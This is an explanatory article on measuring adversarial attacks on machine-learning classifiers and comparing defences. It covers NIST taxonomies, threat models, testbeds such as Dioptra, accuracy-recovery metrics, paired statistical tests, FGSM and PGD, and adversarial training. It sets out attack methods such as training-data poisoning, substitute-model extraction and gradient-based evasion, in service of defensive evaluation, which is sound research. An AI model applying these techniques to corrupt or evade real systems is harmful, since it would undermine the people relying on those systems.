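# Measuring how evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks affect machine-learning models, and comparing the defences

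## Evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks, and the defences against them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. An attacker may disguise the inputs to a trained model (evasion), corrupt the examples from which it learns (poisoning), or query it and infer from its answers something its owner wanted to keep secret (an oracle attack). The field does not cover accidental failures, such as errors that arise because a model's developers collected poor data.

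Research on these attacks predates the present wave of AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces attacks on spam filters back to 2004. It counts more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2021 and July 2024. In a typical experiment, researchers attack a model and measure how much its performance drops, then add a defence and measure how much of the lost performance returns.

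### The classifier and its clean accuracy

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter, for example, classifies emails as "spam" or "legitimate", and researchers have tried all three kinds of attack on spam filters. Developers train the filter instead of writing its rules by hand. They collect a training set of emails that people have labelled, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until the outputs fit the labels. In a simple filter, the parameters are numbers that record how strongly each word counts towards spam. The developers also hold back a test set of labelled emails that they don't use in training.

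Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. For a model f and n test emails, each an input x with a true label y:

clean accuracy = (number of test emails for which f(x) = y) ÷ n

A hypothetical spam filter sorts 1,000 test emails, half of them spam. It lets through 490 of the 500 legitimate emails and catches 480 of the 500 spam emails, so its clean accuracy is 97% (970 of 1,000). Spammers do alter their email, but clean accuracy only measures how the filter performs on email that nobody has altered to beat it.

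### Three classes of attack

In October 2019 NIST published draft IR 8269, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019). It is based on more than a dozen earlier surveys and classifies attacks first by when they happen. Poisoning happens during training. Evasion and oracle attacks happen once the model is in use, and they alter neither the model nor its training data. The draft also covers "data access", in which the attacker obtains some or all of the training data and uses it to build a model to practise attacks on.

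In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model makes a mistake. A spammer might misspell telltale words or pad the message with harmless ones. Attacks on image classifiers can be more systematic. Tabassi and colleagues describe the attack as a constrained optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for a small change to the input that causes a large change in the model's loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The constraint is the perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. Researchers measure the change in a stated norm, a rule for combining the changes to individual pixels into one number. This is harder to apply to email, because words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, and the altered message still has to make sense to its reader. A budget for email might limit the number of changed words.

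Suppose spammers reword all 500 spam emails in the invented test set, and the filter then catches only 150 of them. Its accuracy on spam drops from 96% to 30%, but its clean accuracy is still 97%, because the attack doesn't change the filter or how it classifies the original emails. Evasion therefore needs a separate measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a stated evasion attack within a stated budget. If the spammers don't change the legitimate emails, the filter still classifies 490 of those correctly, so its robust accuracy is (490 + 150) / 1,000, or 64%.

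Poisoning changes the model itself by corrupting its training data. Tabassi and colleagues distinguish injection, in which the attacker adds new training examples, from manipulation, in which the attacker alters the labels or contents of existing ones. (They also count direct tampering with the learning algorithm as poisoning, and call it "logic corruption".) Nelson, Barreno and colleagues reported in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless. The share of the training set that the attacker controls is called the poison fraction. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the attack used spam containing long runs of words that are common in legitimate email. After training on such messages, the filter starts to block legitimate email too.

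If an attack like this left the invented filter passing only 250 of the 500 legitimate emails, its clean accuracy would fall to 73%, and anyone who reran the ordinary test would notice. Nelson and colleagues also built a much narrower, focused attack that stops a victim from receiving particular emails. If that attack made the invented filter block one more legitimate email among the 1,000, its clean accuracy would be 96.9%. The drop would look like noise, even if that email was the only one the attacker cared about. Such attacks are better measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the specific outcome they wanted.

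Oracle attacks do not reduce a model's accuracy. The attacker submits inputs and draws conclusions from the outputs. In model extraction, the attacker learns about the model itself and may obtain its parameters or a working copy. In inversion, the attacker reconstructs training data. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training set. Throughout these attacks, the invented filter still classifies 970 of 1,000 test emails correctly. Accuracy therefore doesn't measure the harm, and researchers have to measure leakage, which is how much the attacker learns.

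An oracle attack can still cost accuracy later on, because it may prepare an evasion attack. Tabassi and colleagues give the steps:

1. The attacker queries the target and collects pairs of inputs and outputs.
2. The attacker trains a substitute model on those pairs until it behaves much like the target.
3. The attacker designs evasive inputs against the substitute, with full view of its parameters.
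4. The attacker sends those inputs to the target. Inputs that fool one model are likely to fool another trained for the same task, a property called transferability.

In March 2020 NIST published a vulnerability notice, CVE-2019-20634, about a commercial spam filter from the email security company Proofpoint. According to the notice, an attacker could collect the scores that the filter wrote into email headers, build a "copy-cat" classifier from them, and use it to craft emails that receive better scores. Proofpoint pointed out in *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) that customers commonly run this engine together with a second scoring service. That is a fair point, because a good score from one engine doesn't prove that a malicious email reached anybody's inbox. Vassilev and colleagues list the episode among demonstrations by researchers, separate from attacks by criminals.

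### From "oracle" to "privacy"

NIST withdrew IR 8269 on 8 March 2023 and replaced it the same day with a new draft, numbered AI 100-2. That draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023), named the three classes evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. The final version of that edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024), followed in January 2024 under the same title. The March 2025 edition keeps "privacy attack", and its glossary has no entry for "oracle attack". NIST's *Motivation*, a page about its test platform Dioptra, still uses the older term and names the third class "Privacy or Oracle attacks".

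The names "oracle attack" and "privacy attack" overlap but don't match exactly. "Oracle" describes the attacker's method, querying the model, while "privacy" describes the result. Some evasion attacks also depend on queries, as do energy-latency attacks, which use specially chosen inputs to make a model slow and expensive to run. "Oracle" also fits poorly when somebody who already has a model's parameters inspects them to test whether a record was in the training data. "Privacy" is awkward too, because stealing a company's model need not expose any person's information. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that conventional computer security would call this a breach of confidentiality, but they follow the usage of the machine-learning field. In practice, an oracle attack is one that queries a model to learn about its training data or to copy its function.

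The 2025 edition also splits its taxonomy between predictive and generative models. It classifies attacks on predictive models, which output a category or a number, as evasion, poisoning or privacy attacks. The part on generative models, such as those behind chatbots, still includes poisoning, but much of the rest covers attacks through prompts.

### Threat models

A claim that the filter has a robust accuracy of 64% means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, what they know, and what they can change or query.

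Vassilev and colleagues group attacks by whether the attacker wants to break availability (make the system useless to everyone), violate integrity (get particular wrong outputs) or compromise privacy. Indiscriminate poisoning, of the kind that ruined SpamBayes, is an availability attack, while evasion and narrowly aimed poisoning are integrity attacks. The 2019 draft instead reserved "availability" for attacks that make a model unusable, for example through unacceptable slowness or denial of access, so readers should check which sense an older paper uses.

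Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker sees the model's parameters and, in NIST's strict definition, also knows the architecture and the training data. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers to queries. A gray-box attacker is anywhere in between, and might know the type of model but not its parameters. Researchers assume white-box access, even though it may seem unrealistic for a spammer, because they want to test the system against the worst case. They also assume it because keeping a model secret gives little protection, since a black-box attacker can follow the four steps above to build a copy and use white-box methods on that. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods can also find evasive inputs without a copy, by querying the target directly, typically fewer than 1,000 times.

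The 2025 edition gives the most detail on the attacker's capabilities. It lists control over training data, the model, test inputs and source code, as well as query access. It adds a restriction called "label limit", under which the attacker can submit training examples but someone else labels them. This happens in malware detection, where anyone can upload a file to a shared threat-intelligence service and antivirus tools then label it.

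A usable threat model for the invented filter might describe a spammer who wants his adverts to reach the inbox. He knows that the filter weighs individual words, but he doesn't know the weights. He can change up to twenty words per message but not the link, and he can send 1,000 trial messages to his own account to see where they land. If he knew the weights, or could change forty words, the measured robust accuracy could drop well below 64% even though the filter was the same. Two papers whose threat models differ in these ways have measured different things. Vassilev and colleagues complain that this is routine, and that readers often can't compare published results at all because reliable benchmarks are lacking.

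### Families of defence

Data sanitisation removes or corrects suspicious training examples before training. Robust training changes the training procedure in ways meant to help the model withstand attack. Its best-known form is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked inputs with the correct labels. Input preprocessing transforms each input before classification, for instance by smoothing an image, to try to undo the attacker's changes. Limits or noise on outputs reduce what an attacker can learn by querying the model, because the operator caps the number of queries or slightly randomises the answers. Differentially private training adds calibrated randomness during training, which puts a mathematical bound on how much anyone can learn from the model about a single training record. Certified methods provide a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within a stated budget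 can change a prediction or cause more than a stated amount of harm.

Gradient masking no longer looks reliable as a defence, though the 2019 draft by Tabassi and colleagues listed it beside adversarial training as a way to improve robustness. An attacker uses the gradient to find the direction in which altering an input raises the loss fastest. Masking flattens or hides the gradient, but it can leave the model's errors unchanged. Tabassi and colleagues themselves noted that an attacker can train a substitute model that doesn't mask its gradients and use it to design the evasive inputs. By 2025, Vassilev and colleagues were reporting that stronger attacks had bypassed gradient masking in several proposed defences.

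A family of defences can apply to more than one class of attack and still miss some attacks within a class. Researchers have proposed differentially private training against both targeted poisoning and membership inference, since limiting the influence of any one record also limits the influence of a poisoned one. It gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the training data but doesn't stop an attacker from copying the model's function. Query limits address extraction, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that a determined attacker with enough resources can get around them.

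Nearly every defence also has drawbacks. Tabassi and colleagues note that defences in both phases often slow a system down and reduce its accuracy. If a defence lowers the invented filter's clean accuracy from 97% to 94%, users lose those three points even when nobody attacks. For evasion and poisoning, one can compare this loss directly with the accuracy that the defence restores under attack, because both are percentages of correctly classified inputs. For oracle attacks, the benefit is a reduction in leakage, which can't be compared directly with a loss of accuracy. If one defence leaks less and another classifies better, we can't say which is better without deciding how much the secret is worth.

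## Designing a controlled comparison and calculating what a defence recovers

To find out what a defence achieves, researchers compare a defended model with an undefended one, testing each with and without an attack and changing as little else as possible. The calculation is easier than choosing which experiments to run and keeping the comparison fair.

### The grid of possible experiments

Six things can vary in a controlled comparison: the model, the dataset, the attack, the attack's budget, the defence and the random seed. The seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and it affects, among other things, a model's initial parameters and the order of its training examples. Each combination of the six is one cell of a grid, and a full factorial design runs every cell.

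A factorial design reveals more than changing one factor at a time, because the factors interact. For example, smoothing an image may undo faint changes to many pixels but do nothing about a large sticker. A researcher who tested smoothing against only one of these attacks would recommend or dismiss it depending on which attack they chose.

To estimate the effect of a defence, researchers compare cells that differ only in the defence. The cells share the same training and test examples, architecture and preprocessing, and the attacker has the same goal, knowledge, budget and computing time in each. Sometimes researchers can't hold everything equal. Adversarial training, for example, computes attacked inputs throughout training, so ten passes through the data take much longer than ten in ordinary training. Researchers then have to match either the number of passes or the training computing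 time, and report which they matched.

The undefended or unattacked baseline is also easy to get wrong. SecML-Torch's *Poisoning Attacks*, a tutorial for a software toolkit, trains a small network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and tests it on 1,000 others. One exercise compares a "normal" model with a "poisoned" one, for which the code swaps the labels on half of the 0s and half of the 1s. The normal model scores 72.4% and the poisoned model 81.6%, so poisoning appears to improve accuracy by nine points. This is probably because the "normal" run reuses training data from an earlier exercise, which had already added a white patch to some images and changed their labels (the text gives the poison fraction as 10%, but the code sets it to 20%). Both models therefore learned from poisoned data. The label swap did work, since the poisoned model classifies 89% of the 0s as 1s, but measuring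 how much it harmed overall accuracy requires a model trained on clean data.

The full grid soon becomes too large to run. Three models, three datasets, ten attacks, four budgets, eight defences (counting "none" as one) and five seeds make 3 × 3 × 10 × 4 × 8 × 5 = 14,400 cells. Evasion happens after training, so a researcher could train 360 models and try all forty combinations of attack and budget on each. Poisoning changes the training data, so each of the 14,400 cells needs its own training run. NIST calls this a "combinatorial explosion" and cites it as a reason for building a test platform.

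In practice, researchers run only part of the grid. They might test all eight defences against all ten attacks at one budget, on one model and one dataset, with five seeds, which takes 400 cells. They could then vary the budget for the strongest attacks only, and repeat the main comparison on a second dataset. This is sensible if they choose the cells before they see the results, but it can miss interactions in the cells they skip. The risk is real for poisoning, because a comparison cited in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a 2022 survey, found that the success of many attacks depends heavily on the experimental setting.

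### Dioptra and the attack toolkits

Dioptra, NIST's test platform for these experiments, is a modular testbed in which researchers can swap datasets, models, attacks and defences (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021, *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation*). According to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*, open-source development started in 2022 and NIST released version 1.0.0 on 26 July 2024. NIST originally built Dioptra to measure attacks on image classifiers, but users can adapt it to other systems, such as speech recognition.

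NIST's *Workflow Architecture* describes experiments in which the user writes each step as a Python function, called a "task". One task might prepare a dataset, another train a model, and another generate attacked inputs. An "entrypoint" chains tasks into a workflow, and a "job" runs that workflow with particular settings. For the grid above, one entrypoint could train and save a model, and another could load that model, attack it and measure its accuracy.

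The settings make the grid manageable because a user can repeat a workflow across many cells without rewriting it. NIST's *Entrypoints* compares them to knobs that the user turns for each job, such as the dataset name or the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters). A testing job can also take the saved model from a training job as its input, so that every attack in a comparison is run against the same model. Before a job runs, Dioptra checks that its parts are compatible and flags mismatches, such as when a task expects a table of data and the user supplies text.

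Dioptra keeps the history of each experiment and its inputs. It also takes snapshots, which NIST's *Dioptra Components* defines as specific versions of a resource, such as a workflow or a saved model, at one point in time. If someone later edits the attack code, a researcher can still find the version behind an old result. These records would help with a discrepancy like the tutorial's 10% and 20%, because anyone could look up the poison fraction the job actually used. The platform can also return the metrics for all jobs in an experiment together, as NIST's *Experiments Client Methods* documents, so researchers don't have to copy numbers from separate runs by hand.

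The current release of NIST's Dioptra software is 1.1.0, according to its package page. Dioptra runs only Python code, and each job needs a running "worker" program connected to a queue. The installation includes two workers that use ordinary processors, but large experiments need more. SC Media reported that experiments typically require substantial computing resources, and that the officially tested set-up was a server with four graphics processors.

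Another limit is that all Dioptra users belong to a single public group. The package page lists access controls as "coming soon", as NIST already did for version 1.0.0. NIST suggests using Dioptra to expose models to a red team, a group that plays the attacker, but until access controls are available, whoever runs a black-box test has to keep the model's parameters from the red team by other means.

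Dioptra also can't check whether an experiment is well designed. It will reproduce a weak attack or a mistaken baseline as accurately as a sound test. The user has to supply the code for the attacks and defences, and usually takes it from a toolkit.

The broadest toolkit is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library that covers evasion, poisoning and extraction attacks, as well as inference of private data. It works with the main machine-learning frameworks and with images, tables, audio and video. IBM started the project and later donated it to the Linux Foundation's AI arm, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. The latest version listed on pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page is 1.20.1, from July 2025.

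*AdvSecureNet* (2024), which introduced a rival toolkit, counted 37 defences in ART and no more than three in any other toolkit it compared, including its own. Adding "no defence" would give 38 options and a grid of 68,400 cells if the other numbers stayed the same. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* also found that ART had the most poisoning attacks and defences, and said that too few studies benchmark them.

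SecML-Torch, the toolkit with the flawed tutorial, works with PyTorch models. It has its own evasion and poisoning attacks and can also run evasion attacks from the Foolbox and Adversarial Library libraries. Researchers can compare several implementations through one interface, which helps when they suspect that an attack failed because of a programming error. They can also replace parts of an attack to suit a particular defence.

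The US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have built the Mjölnir AI Testbed, to which utilities and other energy organisations can upload models for adversarial tests. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* quotes the department's claim that it allows "apples-to-apples comparisons between models". A common set of tests would help with such comparisons, but would not by itself show how much of the difference between two models comes from a defence, because the models may also differ in architecture and training data.

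### Damage, recovered share and accuracy cost

To measure a defence, a researcher needs four accuracies. An invented image classifier serves as the example here:

| | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | C₀ = 95% | A₀ = 5% |
| With defence | C₁ = 87% | A₁ = 53% |

C stands for clean accuracy and A for accuracy under attack. In an evasion experiment, A is the robust accuracy. In an experiment on indiscriminate poisoning, the researcher tests on unmodified inputs throughout, and A is the accuracy of a model trained on poisoned data. C₁ is then the accuracy after applying the defence to clean training data. This measurement is necessary because data sanitisation can remove good examples as well as bad ones.

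Three quantities follow from the table:

damage = C₀ − A₀ = 95 − 5 = 90 points

recovered share = (A₁ − A₀) ÷ (C₀ − A₀) = 48 ÷ 90 = 53%

accuracy cost = C₀ − C₁ = 95 − 87 = 8 points

The attack removes 90 points of accuracy and the defence restores 48 of them, but the defence also lowers accuracy by 8 points when there is no attack. The recovered share is 48 ÷ 90, or 53%, which matches the defended model's accuracy under attack only by coincidence. If the attack had left the undefended model with 20% accuracy, it would have removed 75 points and the defence would have restored 33 of them, or 44%.

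Comparing how far each model's accuracy falls under attack overstates the benefit of a defence that lowers clean accuracy, because the defended model has less to lose. The undefended model loses 90 points and the defended one only 34, which would suggest that the defence removed 62% of the damage, but part of that difference is accuracy the defended model lacked before the attack. An extreme case is a model that gives the same answer for every image and is right 10% of the time. No attack can lower its accuracy, so by this measure it removes all of the damage. Its recovered share is only (10 − 5) ÷ 90, or about 6%, and its clean accuracy is 85 points below the undefended model's.

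The recovered share is unstable when the damage is small. If an attack lowers accuracy by two points and a defence restores one, the share is 50%, but different results on a handful of test inputs could change it to 100% or 0%. The share also doesn't show how serious the attack was, because a defence that restores one of two lost points gets the same score as one that restores 45 of 90. Researchers should therefore publish all four accuracies so that readers can calculate the measures they need.

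These formulas suit attacks whose harm is lost accuracy. For targeted poisoning, the attack success rate replaces A. For oracle attacks, the harm is leakage, but the defence still lowers accuracy by C₀ − C₁.

### The break-even attack rate

Whether 48 points under attack are worth 8 points the rest of the time depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that a fraction p of all inputs are attacked inputs. The average accuracies are then:

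without the defence: 95(1 − p) + 5p

with the defence: 87(1 − p) + 53p

The defended model does better when the gain on attacked inputs, 48p, exceeds the loss on the others, 8(1 − p). That happens when p is greater than 8 ÷ (8 + 48), which is 8/56 or about 14%. At exactly that rate, both models classify about 82% of inputs correctly. The general formula for the break-even rate is:

break-even rate = (C₀ − C₁) ÷ [(C₀ − C₁) + (A₁ − A₀)]

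This treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error on an attacked input does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the gain becomes 480p and the break-even rate falls to 8/488, or 1.6%. A company that filters malware could easily face a ratio like that, because an infection usually does more harm than blocking a harmless file by mistake.

A deeper problem is that the attacker decides when to strike. Suppose that attacked inputs made up 2% of last year's total, and the owner leaves the defence off because 2% is below 14%. If the attacker then saves all his attacks for one afternoon, the model makes the same number of errors over the year as if he had spread them out. But he can choose the afternoon when errors do the most harm, and the model may be right only 5% of the time that afternoon.

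The attack rate also depends on whether the owner uses the defence. Attackers who learn that the model has no defence, and that nearly every attempt works, have a reason to attack more often, which would make last year's 2% a poor forecast. If the owner adds the defence, attackers may move to easier targets. The defence will then appear to lose eight points for no benefit, even if removing it would bring the attackers back.

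The attacker can often choose his inputs too. The 53% is an average over test images, so an attacker who needs only one success can look for an image among the 47% on which the attack works. For example, a spammer with ten versions of an advert may need only one to get past the filter.

The break-even rate is therefore most useful for attacks that arrive at a steady rate from people who don't watch the defence, such as spammers who keep mailing an old template. Against an attacker who adapts, the owner should give more weight to accuracy under attack and to the damage an error could do at the worst moment.

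### Attacking the defended model afresh

The 5% and the 53% should come from two separate runs of the attack. A white-box attacker uses the model's gradient to work out how to alter the images. A defence changes the model and therefore its gradient, so the attacker would compute new alterations. Reusing the attacked images from the undefended model to test the defended one leaves out this step.

In the invented example, the defended model might classify 80% of the replayed images correctly. The recovered share would then appear to be 75 ÷ 90, or 83%, compared with 53% when the researcher runs the attack again on the defended model. The higher figure measures how well errors transfer between models. It is relevant if the threat model describes an attacker who copied the undefended model and can't access the defended one, but it doesn't measure white-box robustness.

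DeepSec was an early platform for comparing attacks and defences on deep-learning models. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which introduced a competing platform, repeated a published criticism that DeepSec had evaluated defences with inputs generated against undefended models, contained incorrect implementations and averaged a defence's robustness. Such faults in a central platform affect every defence it tests, so the comparison looks consistent even though its numbers are wrong.

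The same reasoning applies to poisoning. If a sanitiser removes training examples that look unusual, an attacker who knows about it will craft examples that look ordinary. Poison made for an undefended model tests the sanitiser only against attackers who don't know about it.

Rerunning the same algorithm is only a minimum, because gradient masking can defeat the new run too. When it does, researchers need an adaptive attack designed with knowledge of the defence.

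### Sampling error and paired tests

Even with the right attack, an accuracy measured on 1,000 images is an estimate of the accuracy on all the images of that kind that the model might meet. Each image is either right or wrong, so for a measured accuracy a on n independently drawn inputs, the usual 95% interval is approximately:

a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) ÷ n)

At 53% accuracy, this gives about ±3 points on 1,000 inputs and ±1 point on 10,000. Making the interval three times narrower takes about ten times as many inputs. That can require a lot of computation for evasion attacks, since the attacker may have to compute hundreds of gradient steps for each image. The recovered share is also uncertain, by between three and four points either way for the invented 53% on 1,000 inputs.

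The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a model gets none of 1,000 attacked images right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the test proved the model always fails. A better method, such as the Wilson interval, allows for a true accuracy of up to a few tenths of a percentage point.

Whether an interval is needed depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, reports that NIST now distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", on a wider population of similar questions. The guidance covers AI benchmarks in general, but the distinction also applies here. A claim that a model got 530 of these 1,000 images right in this run needs no interval because it involves no sampling error, but a claim about how the model handles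 attacked images in general does need one.

A comparison between two defences calls for a different calculation. Suppose that defence A scores 53% and defence B scores 50%, each on 1,000 images. If these were separate samples, the difference of three points would have an interval of more than four points either way, and the researcher couldn't say which defence was better. But both normally face the same test images, and a paired test makes use of that. It ignores the images on which both defences succeed or both fail, and looks only at those where they disagree:

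| | Only A correct | Only B correct | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case 1 | 50 | 20 | 930 |
| Invented case 2 | 230 | 200 | 570 |

A is ahead by 30 images in both cases. If the two defences were equally good, each disagreement would have an even chance of favouring A. A split of 50 to 20 or wider would occur less than once in a thousand experiments, so case 1 is good evidence that A is better on images of this kind. A split of 230 to 200 or wider would occur about one time in seven, so case 2 is weak evidence. Statisticians call this calculation McNemar's test.

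The paired test depends on which images each model got right, so it can't be calculated from the two overall accuracies alone. In Dioptra, a metric is a single number, so a researcher would have to save the individual predictions as a separate file.

None of these intervals accounts for the possibility of a better attack. If a model's robust accuracy is 53% ± 1, it would probably score between 52% and 54% on a larger sample against the same attack run in the same way, but another attack within the same budget might reduce its accuracy to 10%.

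### Training runs and tuning

Two models trained in the same way can differ considerably. Because it reuses data, the SecML-Torch tutorial accidentally trains the same network twice on the same poisoned images with the same settings. The first model scores 63.3% on the clean test images and the second scores 72.4%. The gap is well outside the sampling error and presumably comes from random differences in the initial parameters. The tutorial passes over the training data only once, and longer training might narrow the gap. A researcher who had added a useless defence before the second run could have credited it with the nine-point improvement.

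The remedy is to train several models with different seeds and report their average and spread. Suppose five training runs of one defence give robust accuracies of 53%, 49%, 55%, 51% and 52%. The average is 52%, and its 95% interval is nearly ±3 points because five runs are a small sample. Testing each model on 10,000 images won't narrow this interval much, so for a claim about the defence as a method, extra training runs would help more than extra images.

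Seeds also matter inside the attack, since many attacks start from a random change to the image and then improve it. An attacker can restart ten times and keep whichever attempt works, so the researcher should count an image as robust only if the model withstands all ten attempts, rather than average the results. Developers can't retry training in the same way after deploying a model. They may train several models beforehand and choose the best, but they have to choose using data other than the final test set.

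Choosing a defence's settings by their test scores overstates its robustness. Suppose a researcher tries twenty settings, all with a true robust accuracy of 50%, and tests each on 1,000 images. If their errors were independent, the best of the twenty would score about 53% on average, by luck. In practice the settings share many errors, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. To avoid this, researchers train on one part of the data, choose settings on a second part (the validation set), and use a third (the test set) only once, at the end.

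An outside organisation can enforce this by keeping the test data private. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that does so for large models that process images and text (MeriTalk, *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*). Its initial tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, not attacks. A similar service for robustness would also have to run the attacks itself, because anyone who computes an attacked version of an image needs to see the original.

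Unequal effort can bias a comparison even when nobody misuses the test set. If a team tries fifty settings of its own defence but runs a competitor's with default settings, the difference it measures is partly due to the extra tuning. Each defence should get the same number of trials and a similar amount of computing time, and so should the attack on each defence. A team may also attack competitors' methods less skilfully because it usually understands its own best, or give up sooner when attacking its own, and the only real check is for other people to repeat the attacks.

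*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* used the original source code and trained models that each defence's inventors had released. This avoids errors from reimplementing the defences and keeps the settings their inventors chose. But the released models may differ in architecture or training, so differences in their results may not come from the defences alone. Retraining all the models under the same conditions isolates the effect of the defences better, but the researcher then has to tune each defence well. A study could do both and check whether the defences rank differently.

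### Average accuracy and the worst case for each input

Researchers usually run several attacks, and they have to combine the results. Here are invented results for five images and three attacks on one defended model:

| Image | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Correct under all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | correct | correct | yes |
| B | wrong | correct | correct | no |
| C | correct | wrong | correct | no |
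| D | correct | correct | wrong | no |
| E | correct | correct | correct | yes |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

The average accuracy over the three attacks is 80%, and so is the accuracy under the strongest single attack. But each attack fools the model on a different image. An attacker who can try all three and keep whichever works will succeed on images B, C and D, which reduces accuracy to 40%. This per-input worst case is the right figure for a white-box attacker, who can check each attempt on a private copy of the model before using it. SecML-Torch includes modules that combine attacks in this way.

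The average can also rise when the researcher adds a useless attack. A fourth attack that never fooled the model would lift the average to 85%, although the attacker would be no weaker. The per-input worst case would stay at 40%. Adding attacks can only lower this figure or leave it unchanged, so two defences need to face the same attacks for a fair comparison. Otherwise the one that faced fewer has an advantage.

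An average makes sense when the attacker has one attempt, no feedback and no way of knowing which attack will work. The researcher should still weight each attack by how likely the attacker is to use it, because a plain average treats every attack on the researcher's list as equally likely.

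## Fixed evasion attacks and public leaderboards

A per-input worst case depends on which attacks the researcher ran. For evasion of image classifiers, researchers have largely settled on one short list of attacks, run with the same settings on every model. This makes results from different papers comparable, and public leaderboards now use these attacks to rank more than a hundred defended models.

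### Norms and budgets

CIFAR-10, the dataset in most of these experiments, consists of small colour photographs in ten categories. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation δ is a list of 3,072 changes, and researchers mostly measure its size in one of two norms:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest single change, ignoring its sign

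‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₃₀₇₂²)

The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. On the 0-to-255 scale used to store images, this lets the attacker change every value by up to 8, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. The usual ℓ₂ budget is 0.5, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. An attacker could move a single value by half its range, or move every value by only about 2.3/255. Changing every value by 8/255 would give an ℓ₂ size of about 1.74, far over the budget. Each norm therefore allows some changes that the other forbids, so robust accuracy measured in one norm doesn't carry over to the other.

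Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) present the main leaderboard in *RobustBench*. They take their limits on how much an attack can change an image from earlier work, which set them low enough that the correct label should stay the same. They accept that withstanding such small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since a real attacker might rotate the image or change its colours.

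### One gradient step, then many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It needs a single gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each of the image's 3,072 values. A positive entry means that increasing the value would raise the loss, and a negative entry means that decreasing it would. The attacker ignores the size of the entries and moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

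Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that FGSM works because neural networks behave almost linearly. In a linear model, small changes to the inputs add up. If the 3,072 weights have an average size of 0.1, an FGSM step of 8/255 shifts the score by 0.1 × 3,072 × 8/255, or about 9.6, although no single input value has changed visibly. In one of their tests, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

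Real networks are not exactly linear, so the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide to the loss a full ε away. Carlini and Wagner stressed in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that FGSM's inventors designed it to be fast rather than optimal. Projected gradient descent (PGD) corrects its course along the way:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
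2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has left the budget or the valid range of brightness. This is the projection, written Π.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

As a formula, steps 2 to 4 are:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

Take a value that was originally 100, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. The random start might put it at 103. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 105, then 107, and then the projection stops it at 108. If the gradient changes sign on the way, because other pixels have changed too, the value turns back, which FGSM can't do. (For an ℓ₂ budget, the attacker follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to the permitted length.)

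In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) used typical settings, running 20 steps of ε/4 from three random starts and keeping the worst result for each image. Eight steps of that size can cross the whole permitted range, which leaves twelve for refinement.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

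min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of perturbations within the budget, and E is the average over images and their labels. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change to a given image that gives the highest loss. In the outer minimum, the defender looks for parameters that keep the loss low even after that change. Adversarial training alternates between the two by running PGD against the current network on each batch of training images, replacing the images with the attacked versions, and adjusting the parameters to classify those correctly.

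If the defender could solve the inner problem exactly, a low enough loss would guarantee that no attack within the budget succeeds. PGD only approximates the maximum, so it gives no such guarantee. To test the approximation, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but allowed that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that gradient-based attacks don't find.

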